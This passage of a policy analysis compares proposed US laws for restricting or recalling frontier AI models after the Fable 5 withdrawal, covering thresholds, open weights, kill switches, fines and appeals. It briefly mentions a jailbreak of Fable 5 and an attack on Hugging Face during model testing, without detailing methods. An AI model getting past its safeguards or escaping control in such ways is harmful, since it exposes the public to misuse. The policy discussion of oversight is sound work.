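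Events since June support only part of this argument. Most companies did have to wait for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, so partners had exclusive access only briefly. The first company to lose a product was also one of the largest developers, which suggests that size offers little protection without good relations with the White House. A small developer whose model falls below the secret threshold also avoids a review, although it cannot be sure where that threshold is.

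Dario Amodei faces a similar charge over the plan he published in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

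The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and assessments more easily than a start-up can. But the rules in Anthropic's June policy framework, which its draft bill puts into legal form, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. Most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period would also most burden the developer with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic.

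The suspicion is more plausible for other parts of the draft bill, which would override some state laws and stop every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Both changes would help Anthropic. The administration is open to the same criticism, because Trump signed the Joint Commitment after Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it.

Legislators have tried to protect small companies by setting thresholds, but these can leave gaps. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A new company with an exceptionally dangerous model would be exempt until the year after it earned that much.

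The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Its duties grow with a company's revenue and spending on AI, so only the largest developers must hire a licensed private evaluator to assess them continuously. Its emergency power applies to any developer that trains a large enough model, whatever its income. Under this approach, equal treatment means responding the same way to the same danger, while requiring less paperwork from the companies that can least afford it.

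### Models that nobody can recall

Withdrawal works only on hosted models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that open models are less than a year behind the frontier and concludes that a ban can at best delay the problem.

A delay can still be useful if defenders can use the model in the meantime to repair flaws. But a withdrawal that also shuts defenders out wastes some of that time. The cybersecurity experts who opposed the Fable 5 order had reason to fear this.

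The larger problem is that the threat affects hosted models most, and their developers can correct mistakes after release. If customers respond by switching to open-weight models, more of them will use products that nobody can fix or withdraw. According to press reports, the government's review also exempts open-weight models. The exemption may do little harm while those models are less capable than hosted ones, but it will become harder to defend as they improve.

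The obvious remedy is to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether or not its developer intends to publish the weights. The MONITOR Act would require approval at that stage. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies use them internally. The AI Kill Switch Act would do much less about open weights. It would require companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar to be able to cut off users, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model.

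None of these bills could make a Chinese developer submit a model before publishing it. Congress could restrict American companies that host such a model, but not someone who runs it at home. Equal coverage would therefore end an unfair distinction between American developers, but people could still run unreviewed Chinese models.

### Customers and allies

An abrupt withdrawal also harms people who did nothing wrong. Legion LegalTech called the damage to its business existential, and foreign customers lost Fable 5 with no say in the decision. Ball doubts that the industry can finance itself under such conditions, because investors in $100 billion data centres expect to serve customers worldwide rather than a hundred approved companies.

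Recalls always inconvenience somebody, and few people would want a government to leave a dangerous product on sale to spare its users. The harm to those users is easier to justify if officials have tried something less drastic or had no time to try. In June, Anthropic might instead have blocked all requests about software security while it trained a better filter. Programmers would have complained, and nobody knows whether this would have stopped the jailbreak, but lawyers and students could have kept using the model.

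The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed answer to this problem. Officials writing its rules would have to consider requiring companies to be able to:

- slow a model down;
- disable one of its abilities;
- suspend it; or
- move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could respond to an incident by ordering action in proportion to the danger, and the company would have to tell users how the order might affect them. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses may still worry about relying on a model the government can stop. But the government has already shown that it can stop a model without this bill, and with much less regard for its users.

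The effect on allies has received less attention. Conner also asked whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute often tests American models before release. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER Act gives allied governments a role. Congress could at least require officials to notify allies of an order and exempt their testers from it, since those testers might help find a solution.

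### What the bills would change

The June export order, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act differ most in how long a restriction can last and what officials must show:

| | June export order | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of a disaster above a stated size | A listed type of incident has occurred |
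| Measures short of shutdown | None at first, then exemptions for chosen users | Partial restrictions and usually a chance to fix the problem | Proportionate action, such as suspending certain accounts |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None |
| Explanation | No details of the flaw, according to Anthropic | Reasons and conditions for lifting the order | Report to Congress |
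| Appeal | Narrow grounds in court | Quick hearing, then a federal trial court | Request within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
| Effect on other federal powers | None | Replaces them for this type of risk | None |

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to either of the events that led to it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), its sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the attack on Hugging Face and complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Anthropic's models. But the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Fable 5 jailbreak caused no known deaths or large losses, and Amazon's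 researchers found it without anyone losing control of the model.

In a case like Fable 5, officials would probably turn to export controls again, and the FRONTIER Act would not stop them. The bill tries to prevent this by making its emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Commerce Secretary could do the same, argue that this is a different type of risk, and avoid the bill's hearing and deadlines. Anthropic's draft would close that gap by barring other agencies from suspending models on any ground, but it might also block a legitimate export control. Congress could instead apply the same time limits and rights of appeal to any order that takes a released model away from the American public, whatever law officials use.

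Both House bills would also let the government impose fines, a penalty stronger than a phone call but weaker than a shutdown. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to follow its own safety framework, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for defying an order. A few days of such fines would be a small sum for the largest developers, but officials could respond to an ordinary violation without cutting off every customer.

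Neither bill contains a real safe harbour. The AI Kill Switch Act forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but a developer that passed every government test could still have its product withdrawn the next day. The SAFE AI Act would increase a developer's liability by extending it to unintended harm that its models cause to others.

A complete exemption would be unwise because people keep discovering new things a model can do. A limited one could work like foreign investment reviews. Once testers had cleared a model, officials could restrict it only if new evidence appeared, the developer had misled them or the model had changed substantially. The Fable 5 jailbreak was new evidence, so this rule would not have prevented an order in June, but officials would have had to say what they had learned since their own tests.

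The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other bills on one concern of people who want slower AI development, because it would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If the safety standards were among the delayed parts, developers could face emergency halts for more than a year before they could read the standards. Like the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, the bill would also give more power to the Commerce Department, which already tests models and issues export orders.

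Some safety advocates think the FRONTIER Act requires too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version let developers decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. It also warned that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private evaluators the bill relied on would take years to establish. Representative Lori Trahan revised the bill to keep state laws that give more protection, according to a summary published on 19 November. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

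None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan, with Obernolte on the July version | Introduced in July, revised in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer and Lawler | With two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft |
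| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Announced on 3 December |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No known sponsor | Shared privately with members of Congress |

Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then will have to start again in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be in the House leadership. Several of the proposals have Republican support, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised version. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump would have to sign a bill limiting his own administration's freedom to act, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override his veto.
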